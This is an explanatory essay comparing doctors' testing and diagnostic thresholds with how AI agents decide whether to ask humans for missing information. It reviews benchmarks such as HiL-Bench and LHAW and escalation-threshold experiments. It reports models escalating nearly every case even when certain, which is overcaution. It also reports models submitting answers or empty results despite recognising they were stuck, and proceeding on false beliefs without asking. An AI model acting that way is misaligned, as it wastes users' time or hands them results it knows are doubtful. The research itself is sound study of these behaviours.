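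The gap is so large because an unnecessary scan at worst costs a few hundred dollars and leads to some unneeded treatment, while a missed embolism can kill. However, the estimate assumes that the signs doctors see but records omit are distributed similarly across groups of patients. If people recently out of hospital seldom arrive with chest pain, for example, doctors may already be scanning everyone in that group who needs a scan.

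*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) found a similar pattern in testing for heart attacks. It compared doctors' testing decisions with a machine-learning model's predictions of each emergency patient's risk. Doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk, who gained little from it. They also failed to test patients at predictably high risk, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died.

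A doctor might have had good reasons for not testing a patient that weren't in the model's data. The researchers therefore checked what later happened to these patients, and compared similar patients who arrived during hospital shifts that tested more or less often. They still found mistakes in who was tested. Doctors seemed to think about risk too simply and to give too much weight to typical heart attack symptoms, such as chest pain. A financial incentive to test could explain why doctors test too much, but not why the same doctors also test too little.

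An agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it asks whenever a request contains an obviously vague word, such as "recent" or "large", but never when an ordinary word like "quarter" has two meanings. Its users would complain about both pointless questions and wrong reports. Telling it to ask less would reduce the pointless questions but not the wrong reports, and telling it to ask more would do the reverse.

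### When less skill looks like more caution

The doctors in the CT study might also differ in how well they judge risk. Abaluck and colleagues mostly assumed that they didn't, but still found widely varying thresholds when they relaxed that assumption. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) focuses on differences in skill among radiologists in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, who decided from chest X-rays whether patients had pneumonia. Radiologists read tests instead of ordering them, but like the doctors in the CT study, they estimate the chance of disease and act if it is high enough.

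The setting also removes most of the problem that some doctors see sicker patients than others. Which radiologist reads an X-ray depends largely on who is available when the patient arrives, so across 5.5 million X-rays, radiologists working at the same place and time saw similar patients. Even so, moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%.

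The researchers then counted misses, which they defined as patients sent home without a diagnosis who returned with pneumonia within ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more, whereas they would have missed fewer if all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, the miss rate was 0.7 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile than at the 10th, which a difference in caution can't explain.

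Lower skill can account for both facts. A radiologist who finds it hard to tell pneumonia from a harmless shadow, and who considers a missed case much worse than a false alarm, will sensibly diagnose the doubtful cases too. This adds many false alarms and still leaves some cases undetected. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia, where a miss is seven times as costly as a false alarm:

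| | Diagnoses | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled radiologist | 105 | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| Less skilled radiologist | 130 | 12 | 42 | 126 |
| Less skilled radiologist, limited to 105 diagnoses | 105 | 20 | 25 | 165 |

A hospital manager who saw only the first column might conclude that the second radiologist was too cautious and impose a limit on diagnoses. The two radiologists would then have the same diagnosis rate, but the less skilled one's patients would be worse off.

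Chan and colleagues describe the difference between skill and threshold with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots the share of real cases that a radiologist catches against the share of healthy patients wrongly diagnosed. Lowering the threshold raises both shares and moves the radiologist along the curve. A more skilled radiologist has a higher curve and catches more real cases while wrongly diagnosing the same share of healthy patients.

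Researchers can sometimes rank two radiologists by skill without estimating the whole curve. If the two see similar patients, a radiologist with both a higher diagnosis rate and a higher miss rate must be less skilled. So must one who makes ten fewer diagnoses than the other and misses fifteen more cases. A higher threshold for diagnosis could explain at most ten of those extra misses, because each withheld diagnosis can add only one.

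To measure how much skill matters, the researchers fitted a model in which each radiologist receives an imperfect signal of the patient's condition. The signal's correlation with the truth averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists acted as if a miss was 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, with a range from 5.6 to 7.9. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary of the study, giving every radiologist the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39%, and giving them all the same preferences would reduce it by 29%. These figures don't have to add up to 100%, because each comes from equalising one factor while the other still varies. Equal skill would also remove 78% of the variation in miss rates, but equal preferences would not change it significantly.

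The researchers also simulated imposing the single threshold that would be best if all radiologists were equally skilled. False alarms fell but misses rose, and the overall result was worse than leaving radiologists alone. Tailoring thresholds to each radiologist's skill improved results modestly. Raising the least skilled quarter to the level of the 25th percentile helped far more than any change in thresholds. Skill may partly reflect effort, since the more accurate radiologists spent longer on their reports, though they wrote shorter ones.

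These conclusions depend on the radiologists having similar patients. A radiologist who got sicker patients would have more diagnoses and more misses without being any less skilled. Chan and colleagues found that patients' recorded characteristics did little to predict which radiologist they got, and the main results held at the hospitals where the radiologists' patients were most alike. The conclusion about the single threshold also depends on whose priorities count. Chan and colleagues used the average radiologist's view of how bad a miss is. If misses were less serious than radiologists think, a rule that reduced false alarms would look better.

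For an AI agent, asking corresponds to a diagnosis, and going ahead on a task that needed a question corresponds to a miss. Researchers can give two agents the same tasks, some of which are missing information the agent needs. If one agent asks on more tasks and also goes ahead wrongly on more, it is worse at telling the tasks apart, whatever its threshold for asking. Researchers can't count radiologists' false alarms directly, because once a patient is on antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. Agents are easier to judge because a researcher who has removed information from a task, as Elfeki and colleagues did, knows which questions were necessary.

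Like the radiologist with limited skill, an agent that is poor at recognising when it lacks information may be right to ask often if its errors have serious consequences. If it had to ask as rarely as a more perceptive agent does, its users would be worse off.

### The same written case for every doctor

Researchers can remove differences between patients more directly by giving every doctor the same patient. They do this with vignettes, short written cases that describe a patient and ask what the doctor would do. Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, used vignettes to investigate why Medicare spends nearly twice as much per patient in some parts of the United States as in others.

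Two of their cases described men aged 75 and 85 with the most severe grade of heart failure, who had symptoms even at rest and were already on the best available medication. Such patients have up to a 50% chance of dying within a year. Guidelines recommended a frank conversation about palliative care, which aims at comfort, and advised against most further procedures, explicitly including an implanted defibrillator. Even so, 62% of cardiologists said they would recommend a defibrillator for the younger man most or all of the time, and only 29% said they would usually discuss palliative care with him.

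The researchers called doctors who consistently chose intensive treatment beyond the guidelines "cowboys" and those who consistently discussed palliative care "comforters". About 24% of the doctors were cowboys and 37% were comforters, with a few in both groups. In another vignette, the researchers asked how soon a patient with a stable condition should come back. The guidelines for heart patients allowed 4 to 12 months, but 21% of cardiologists wanted to see the patient in less than 4 months.

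In a separate survey of Medicare patients, many said they would want more care, and 73% said they would want a heart test even if their doctor thought it unnecessary. Cutler and colleagues then compared both sets of answers with actual spending in 74 regions, which cover about half of the Medicare population.

The shares of cowboys and comforters among a region's doctors explained 36% of the regional variation in spending on patients' last two years of life. Adding how often doctors wanted follow-up visits raised this to 62%. Patients' preferences alone explained 20%, and adding them to the doctors' answers raised the total only to 66%. The extra spending didn't appear to improve results. Among 560,000 heart attack patients, those in regions with more cowboys were no more likely to survive the year.

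Cutler and colleagues also estimated that if there were no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter and all followed the guidelines on return visits, Medicare's end-of-life spending would fall by 35% in these regions, and its total spending by up to 12%. These are shares of the money spent, whereas the 62% is a share of the differences between regions. The researchers call the calculation conjectural. It assumes that changing doctors' views would change spending as much as the comparison between regions implies.

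The researchers attribute these differences to doctors' beliefs about which treatments work, but they count as "beliefs" whatever their other explanations left over. They asked about pay, type of practice, fear of malpractice suits, and pressure from patients and colleagues. Some of these factors mattered. For example, doctors who worked alone or with one partner were more likely to be cowboys than those in larger groups. Together, the factors explained no more than 16% of the differences between individual doctors. The rest could include beliefs about treatment, but also habit, or attitudes to death that no question covered.

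The comparison with patients is also uneven. The survey matched doctors and patients only by region, with around 13 doctors and 20 patients in each. Patients had to imagine situations that most had never faced, which would make their preferences look less important than they are. Cutler and colleagues cite research by Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, who followed Medicare patients as they moved between regions and attributed about half of the regional difference in spending to the patients. That half includes the patients' health as well as their wishes, so both studies can be right.

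A vignette measures what doctors say they would do, and earlier research found that such answers predict their behavior reasonably well. Researchers don't need to rely on what an AI agent says it would do, because they can give it the task and see whether it asks for human input.

They also have to decide how much the task should reveal. The vignettes gave doctors all the relevant facts, so a doctor could not go wrong by failing to notice something. The equivalent for an agent would be a task with a note saying that "quarter" might mean fiscal or calendar quarters. An agent that still doesn't ask is either confident in its guess or willing to proceed with little confidence. An agent that asks only when given the note missed the ambiguity without it. Running both versions therefore separates failing to notice an ambiguity from noticing it and not asking, which look identical in ordinary use.

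### AI models as diagnosticians

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, compares doctors and AI models on a fixed set of cases. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or model starts with a brief description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A separate AI model holds the full case and releases only what the doctor or model requests. Every test and every round of questions has a price.

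| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | about $3,000 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | about $2,700 |
| o3 | 79% | about $7,900 |
| o3 inside MAI-DxO | 80% | about $2,400 |

GPT-4o and o3 are OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o spent slightly less than the physicians and was right more than twice as often, so the amount someone spends is a weak indicator of how well they choose or interpret tests. But the physicians were at a disadvantage because they had to work without search engines or reference books.

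The journal's cases also favour anyone who orders a lot of tests. Every patient has a serious and unusual condition, so false alarms can't harm healthy people, and false alarms accounted for much of the cost of CT scans in the Medicare study. A model that did well on these cases could still order far too many tests in an ordinary clinic.

It is hard to say why o3 spent nearly three times as much as GPT-4o, because the two models differ in so many ways. o3 may have had a lower threshold for ordering tests, and the extra results may have made it more accurate, or it may have reasoned better about similar information. The last two rows of the table are more informative because both use o3. MAI-DxO is a harness that makes a model work through each case in several roles, one of which is to watch the cost. With it, o3 was as accurate as it was alone and spent less than a third as much. Most of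 what o3 spent on its own was therefore unnecessary, and adding the harness was enough to prevent it.

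## Noticing that information is missing

An agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. Some gaps are visible in the instructions, such as a request to email "the team" in a company with six teams. Others appear only during the work. An agent preparing the quarterly report may have no reason to question what "quarter" means until it opens the accounts and finds two sets of dates. If it never opens them, it has no doubt to weigh against the downside of asking, so its threshold for asking makes no difference.

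### Hiding gaps in complete tasks

HiL-Bench, the set of 300 tasks that Elfeki and colleagues released in April 2026, tests whether agents find gaps that appear only during the work. The tasks come from two existing collections. Half are programming jobs from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are questions from BIRD that an agent answers by querying a database. The researchers chose tasks that leading models already did well and hid three to five gaps in each.

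The agent has its usual tools plus one called ask_human. Its instructions say that this tool reaches a knowledgeable colleague, and that the agent should ask when it can't work something out from the materials. The colleague is in fact another AI model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets a gap on the list, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers two gaps gets the answer to only one of them.

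Specialists created the gaps, and independent reviewers checked them. A missing value had to be one that an experienced programmer couldn't guess. An exact colour code qualified, but the number of times to retry a failed connection did not, because many programmers would correctly guess three. The researchers then tested each task with and without the missing answers. They kept it only if models that couldn't ask solved it less than 5% of the time and at least one model reached 85% with all the answers supplied. A model that fails one of these tasks has therefore probably failed because it didn't get the answers, rather than because the task was too hard.

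The simulated colleague recognised 91% of the questions that human judges considered valid. At that rate, an agent that asked one good question about each of four gaps would get all four answers on the first attempt only about 69% of the time, though it could reword a question and try again.

### Scoring the questions

An agent could find most of the gaps by asking about everything, so Elfeki and colleagues score its questions in two ways. Precision is the share of its questions that target a real gap. Recall is the share of the gaps that it asks about. Ask-F1 combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

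Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 15%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

Ask-F1 weights a wasted question and a missed gap equally, though they are seldom equally bad. An agent that asks four questions and finds three of the five gaps scores 67%, and so does one that asks seven and finds four. If each question takes 5 minutes of the user's time and each missed gap takes 40, the first agent takes 100 minutes and the second takes 75. A high Ask-F1 is good evidence that an agent can tell real gaps from imaginary ones, but the highest-scoring agent doesn't necessarily ask the right amount.

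### The results in April

As Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Bench*, a short summary of their findings, leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information from the start. When models had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they did much worse:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Questions per coding task | Questions per database task | Tasks solved (pass@3) |
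|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 40% | 49% | 44% | 4.7 | 4.5 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 39% | 48% | 43% | 2.7 | 6.6 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 53% | 25% | 34% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 56% | 18% | 28% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4% |

Tasks had an average of 3.8 gaps each, and GPT-5.3 Codex asked too few questions to find more than a third of them, even if every question had been good. Claude found about half of the gaps but solved only a quarter of the tasks, because an agent usually needs all the answers to solve a task. An agent with a 50% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in one run out of 16. Over three runs, it would find all four at least once about 18% of the time.

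Claude and Gemini found far more gaps in the database tasks (61% and 59%) than in the coding tasks (35% and 36%). Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models' extensive knowledge of ordinary programming supplies a familiar default before they notice that anything is missing, while a company's private definitions are more obviously unknown. This may explain the results for Claude and Gemini, but both GPT models found slightly more gaps in the coding tasks.

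These figures don't show why the GPT models asked so little. A model could have high precision and low recall because it seldom notices gaps or because it notices them but asks only when it is very unsure. Grok 4.20, from xAI, had lower precision (19%) and recall (28%) than both Claude and Gemini. A higher threshold for asking could have reduced Grok's recall but should have raised its precision, so Grok must have been worse at spotting gaps or at wording its questions.

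### How the models failed

Elfeki and colleagues had an AI model sort over 3,600 failed runs by what went wrong, and checked samples of its work by hand. They found a different pattern of failure for each of the three companies' models.

On database tasks, acting on false beliefs accounted for 76–89% of the GPT models' reasoning failures, and the share was similar when the models could ask questions. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind, apparently without realising that it had changed the task. In another, it used a column called "economic_resilience" to measure "stable economic conditions", even though notes supplied with the database stated that the column did not exist. Neither run shows any sign of doubt that could have led to a question.

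Claude more often noticed a problem but did nothing useful about it. In 45% of the failures in which it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In some database runs, it reasoned that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. The researchers saw no other model describe a task as infeasible. Claude also tended to explore at length without running the query it needed.

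The 45% figure represents nine of only 20 database runs, and Claude couldn't have asked for help in any of them because it had no ask_human tool. With the tool, the figure was eight of 20. The other models also submitted answers despite clear evidence that something was wrong. With the tool available, GPT-5.3 Codex did so in 12 of 34 failures and Gemini in 11 of 35. Claude may well be more likely to state its doubts, but these samples are too small to show that it ignores them more often.

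Gemini asked many questions on the database tasks, but Elfeki and colleagues describe them as too vague to get the missing information. Having someone to ask still helped it take the critical step. Without the tool for asking questions, it never took that step in 28 of its 50 failures in using the database, compared with three of 17 with the tool. Most of the other failures with the tool were wrong actions.

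Only the GPT models' main problem is failing to notice that information is missing. An instruction to look harder for gaps might help them, but Claude would need to act on the doubts it already has, and Gemini would need to ask narrower questions.

### The leaderboard in December

Newer models do far better. On the HiL-Bench leaderboard at the start of December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.67%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33%. GPT-5.3 Codex came last of 41 entries with 4.33%. The text beside the table still lists 24% as the best result, which was Claude Opus 4.6's score in the spring.

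The percentages in the table are pass@3, not Ask-F1. GPT-5.3 Codex originally had a pass@3 of 4% and an Ask-F1 of 28%, and only the pass@3 agrees with its current figure. The margins of error also match those for a count of passes and failures on 300 tasks.

The test has probably changed, because several older models now score higher than they did. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 24% to 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 20% to 35% and GPT-5.5 from 29% to 40%, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex hardly moved. Elfeki and colleagues give no reason. Agents may now be allowed more steps before they have to stop, which would help Claude, which explored for a long time, more than the GPT models that acted quickly. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a related set of leaderboards, the organisers doubled the limit for newer models from 250 steps to 500 in July 2026, but they have not described a similar change to HiL-Bench.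 Comparing models within the December table is therefore safer. The leader there is 41 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, whereas using Claude's old score would put the gap at 56 points.

Even within that table, scores differ greatly between versions from the same developer:

| Models | Pass@3, from older to newer versions |
|---|---|
| GPT | 5.4: 10%; 5.5: 40%; 5.6 Sol: 32%; 6 Astra: 65% |
| Claude Opus | 4.6: 38%; 4.7: 42%; 4.8: 35%; 5: 57%; 5.5: 59% |
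| Claude Fable | 5: 56%; 5.2: 77% |
| MiniMax | M2.5: 6%; M3: 38%; M3.1 Flash: 66% |
| Kimi | K2.6: 19%; K3: 43%; K3.1 Pro: 61% |

Some of these models ran at different effort settings, so small differences between them mean little. But the jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is as large as many of the gaps between rival companies' models, and anyone who learned in April that GPT models don't ask would soon have had outdated information.

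A model could get a higher pass@3 by noticing more gaps or by asking about everything, because pass@3 doesn't penalize wasted questions. The original results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are more informative because they include the questions. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, recall rose from 25% to 53%, while precision stayed at 53%. If OpenAI had only lowered the model's threshold for asking, the extra questions would have been about gaps it was less sure of, and precision would probably have fallen. GPT-5.5 therefore seems better at noticing gaps, or at asking about them clearly.

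Developers may also have prepared their models for this kind of test. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, and Elfeki and colleagues had already shown that reinforcement learning on such tasks improves a model's questions. Scale Labs, the part of the AI data company Scale AI that runs the leaderboard, has a rule that a model can appear only the first time its developer encounters the questions. But the table includes seven Claude models, so it is unclear how strictly Scale Labs applies the rule.

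### Gaps that may not matter

Every gap in HiL-Bench matters, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would ignore harmless ones. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also includes harmless gaps. The researchers automatically removed information from tasks in three existing collections, which cover online tool use, office work in a simulated company, and code repair.

First, Gemini 3 Flash divided each task's instructions into separate pieces of information, such as the goal, a limit, the name of an input file or a piece of background knowledge. It then estimated how much harm a wrong value would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could recover the right one (guessability), scoring each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The pieces with the highest priority for removal were those with the highest value of

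criticality × (1 − guessability)

The exact name required for an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, since the agent cannot discover it. An essential input file that the agent could find by listing a folder's contents scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

The researchers tried three ways to remove a piece of information. One task was to give a spreadsheet's header cells a sky-blue background, and its instructions included the colour code. In one version, they deleted the colour, leaving only "change the background color". In a vaguer version, they replaced it with "a specific shade of blue", and in a generic one, with "an appropriate color".

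Finally, they ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing information mattered. They classed a gap as critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded and the results varied, and harmless if every attempt succeeded. They discarded versions that had become a different but complete task, such as "find all users" when the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34. The final collection has 285 versions, all made by deletion, with 121 critical, 94 divergent and 70 harmless gaps.

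In a trial on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the versions with information deleted but only 19% of those with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to guess confidently at what a phrase like "the file" means, whereas a missing phrase is easier to notice. This is plausible, and the word "quarter" would hide a gap in the same way. But the trial measured success, not how often the agent noticed a problem, so it doesn't test the explanation directly.

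### Who asked, and on which tasks

Pu and colleagues then gave five models a tool for asking a simulated user, who knew the original instructions. The ask rates varied widely:

| Model | Online tools | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

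GPT-5.2 asked the most on all three kinds of task, but many of its questions added little. On the tasks with online tools, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 percentage points more of the tasks when they could ask, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. An AI model reviewed the runs and judged that GPT-5.2 had asked too much in 38% of the runs where it asked anything, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 also tended to combine several questions into one.

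On code repair, the ability to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91% and left Claude Sonnet 4.5's unchanged at 79%. GPT-5.2's gain probably overstates how much asking helped. When it couldn't ask, it solved none of the tasks classed as critical and all of the others, which suggests that the researchers classed the tasks by its own runs. A second attempt at tasks chosen because the first attempt failed would tend to go better even without questions. Claude solved 45% of the same critical tasks without asking, so it was sometimes right not to ask, but it failed more than half of them and rarely asked for help.

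These ask rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The agents' instructions warned that the task might be missing critical information, told them to ask for any missing details, and mentioned an automatic grader that required exact answers. The warning gave the agents a reason to look for gaps before they had seen any. Gulati and colleagues, who used office tasks from the same collection, recorded ask rates more than 30 percentage points lower for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

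### When questions seem cheap or costly

Pu and colleagues also varied how disruptive a question would seem. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the online-tool tasks with one of three notes added to its instructions. The first described a supervisor waiting in a live session to answer questions, and told Claude not to guess. The second described a user who was available but working on other things. The third described a busy executive, and told Claude to make reasonable assumptions about minor details and interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The researchers did 300 runs with each note and measured progress by the share of intermediate checkpoints Claude passed.

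| Note about the user | Questions asked | Gain in checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Available user | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |

Claude asked fewer than half as many questions of the executive as of the supervisor. It was also fairly sensible about which gaps to ask about, averaging 0.99 questions per run when the gap was critical and the supervisor was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was harmless and the executive was busy.

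Claude gained less per question as it asked more. It asked the executive 124 questions, which added about 0.13 points each. With no note, it asked 62 more, which added about 0.11 points each, and it asked the waiting supervisor another 80, which added about 0.03 each. If the supervisor really had nothing else to do, even the last 80 might have been worthwhile.

The tasks and the model were the same each time, so Claude must have been able to notice many of the gaps it didn't ask about when the user was an executive. It stayed silent about those gaps because of its threshold for asking or its instructions, not because it failed to notice them. But the notes also gave direct orders, "Do not guess" and "make a reasonable assumption", so the experiment can't show how much Claude would have adjusted if it had learned only how busy the user was. Pu and colleagues tested the notes on only one model.

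### Do the patterns belong to the models?

Elfeki and colleagues call the failure patterns in HiL-Bench "model-level", meaning that each comes from the model and not from the particular task. Their experiment supports part of this claim. The models worked on the same tasks with the same instructions and harness, so something about the models must explain why GPT-5.4 found half as many gaps as Claude Opus 4.6.

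It is harder to show that the patterns would persist elsewhere. The researchers argue that the patterns held across coding and database tasks, but the models' failures looked much more alike on coding tasks, and Gemini asked fewer than half as many questions there as on database tasks. In LHAW, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ask rate was 79% on office work but 11% on code repair. The April study also used only one harness, so it couldn't show how a model would behave in another. By May, its researchers were describing asking as "no longer a model-only capability" (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026, in *HiL-Dynamics*).

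Models from the same company don't reliably behave alike either. GPT-5.2 asked more than any other model in LHAW, whereas GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 asked the least of the four models in the April comparison. OpenAI may have changed the models between versions, but the tests also differed. LHAW removed information from the instructions and warned the agents about it, while HiL-Bench hid many gaps in the materials and gave no such warning. A model that checks its instructions carefully at the start but rarely stops later would notice gaps well in LHAW and badly in HiL-Bench. GPT-5.2's habit of bundling questions would also count against it in HiL-Bench, where the simulated colleague answers only one question at a time.

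The most important limit of HiL-Bench is that it requires agents to resolve every gap by asking. In ordinary work, an agent can often find the answer in a file, use a sensible default, or state its assumption and let the user correct it. Suppose those methods settle 90% of apparent gaps. An agent that always relied on them would usually be right and would spare its user many questions, but it would fail almost every task in HiL-Bench, which excludes gaps that those methods could settle. Its low recall would look like a failure to notice the gaps, even if it had noticed each one and expected to resolve it without asking.

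A test could separate these explanations by mixing tasks with no missing information, tasks where the agent can find what is missing by searching, and tasks where only a person can supply it. After each run, researchers could ask the agent to list what information had been missing. An agent that listed the right items but hadn't asked about them would have noticed they were missing, and its confidence or its threshold for asking would explain why it didn't ask.

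## Self-confidence and the point at which a model asks

Once an agent has noticed an ambiguity, whether it asks depends on how confident it is and on its threshold, the level of confidence it needs to proceed without asking. Overconfidence and a low threshold both make an agent ask less often, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju designed an experiment to measure confidence and threshold separately.

### Reading a threshold from behaviour

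The researchers used records of people's past decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. Each case has two possible answers, and the record shows which is right.

Each case came with a hint from a decision tree, a simple statistical model, about how predictable similar cases had been. For a loan, the hint might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This gave the AI model a figure for its chance of being right, so it didn't have to rely on its own estimate. The AI model made a prediction and explained it in a sentence. A second message then gave it the choice of implementing the prediction or escalating to a person. Because this message always offered the choice, a model couldn't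 go wrong by failing to notice that it should ask.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested two models from each of four families, with 250 cases for each condition. In the basic version they didn't mention what an error or a person's time would cost, so each model had to decide how to weigh one against the other.

The researchers then plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy and fitted one straight line per model to the results from all the data sets. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which its line crosses 50% escalation, whatever policy its output describes. For example, if the line falls from 90% escalation at 50% accuracy to 10% at 100% accuracy, the implicit threshold is 75%. The last column below gives the cost ratio that would justify each threshold under the threshold rule.

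| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, relative to escalating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no ratio |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no ratio |

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano come from the same company and generation, but their thresholds are 38 points apart. Given a hint that the accuracy was 80%, GPT-5-mini would usually go ahead and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate. Either choice could be right, depending on how harmful a mistake would be.

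### Recovering a model's estimate of itself

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and measured how often a model escalated to find out how accurate it takes itself to be. Suppose the model in the example now escalates 26% of cases. On its line, that rate corresponds to an accuracy of 90%, so the model is behaving as if it were right 90% of the time. The researchers call this its self-estimated accuracy, though they infer it from the model's behavior and the model never states it. If its predictions are actually right 78% of the time, it is overconfident by 12 points.

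They made 304 such comparisons, each for one model on one type of case, and found overconfidence in 201 (66%). The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their actual accuracy averaged 75–80%. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on nearly every type of case, by as much as 41 points.

A model can seem well calibrated on average, with its confidence close to its accuracy, and still misjudge itself badly on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, and its actual accuracy averaged 78%, but it underestimated itself by 38 points on one type of loan case and overestimated itself by 27 points on one type of Wikipedia comment. If a company used it for both jobs, people would check loan decisions it got right while toxic comments went through unchecked.

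Confidence and threshold varied largely independently. Mixtral estimated its own accuracy highest and had one of the two highest thresholds, so it was overconfident yet cautious. GPT-5-mini had the lowest threshold, although it underestimated its accuracy on most types of case. Overconfidence was therefore not the main reason it escalated so little, and making it less confident would push most of its self-estimates, already too low, further from its true accuracy.

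### How far to trust the numbers

A straight line describes some of these models poorly. Several escalated more often at some higher accuracy levels than at lower ones, either because they were inconsistent or because something besides accuracy affected them. If a model's real curve crosses 50% more than once, the model has no single threshold. Fitting one line to all the data sets also mixes differences between tasks with the effect of accuracy. GPT-5-mini's line doesn't cover the same tasks as GPT-5-nano's, because a content filter kept GPT-5-mini from doing the film comparisons.

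A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line is still above 50% at 100% accuracy, so the model would escalate most cases even when the hint made the answer certain. No model can be right more than 100% of the time, so the researchers had to extend the line past the possible range to find where it crosses 50%. The result shows that Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral were both very ready to escalate, but not which was more so.

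The self-estimates are even more fragile, because a small error in the escalation rate changes them a lot when a model's line is nearly flat. In the example above, the rate falls by 1.6 points for every point of accuracy, so an error of 4 points in the rate would change the self-estimate by 2.5 points. If the rate fell by only 0.4 points for every point of accuracy, the same error would change the self-estimate by 10 points. This makes Mixtral's 97% hard to interpret. A model with a threshold above 100% would escalate more than half of its cases even at 97% accuracy, so Mixtral was handing most decisions to a person. It may have been both very confident and very cautious. It may instead have responded little to the hints, in which case the 97% is weak evidence about its confidence.

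The method also assumes that a model uses the hint as its estimate of its own chance of being right. A model that rated its own accuracy above the decision tree's would escalate less than the hint warranted, making its threshold look lower than it was. The measured threshold would then partly reflect the self-confidence that the experiment was meant to remove.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that neither size nor design predicts a model's threshold. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model had a lower one, so the threshold doesn't simply rise or fall with size. But the study included only four pairs to compare, and the two Llama models also belong to different generations. Most of the eight models were small or already dated, and all the tasks were yes-or-no predictions. An agent writing a report can be wrong in many more ways, and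 it can ask about one detail without giving up the whole decision.

### Does confidence drive the decision?

The threshold model assumes that an agent compares its confidence with a cut-off. A language model might instead escalate because a case resembles those that people escalate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers. Each model answered every question once, then again with the option to abstain.

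For confidence, they used the probability that the model had assigned to its chosen answer the first time, rescaled to match how often such answers were right. They then fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line:

chance of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^((C − T)/s))

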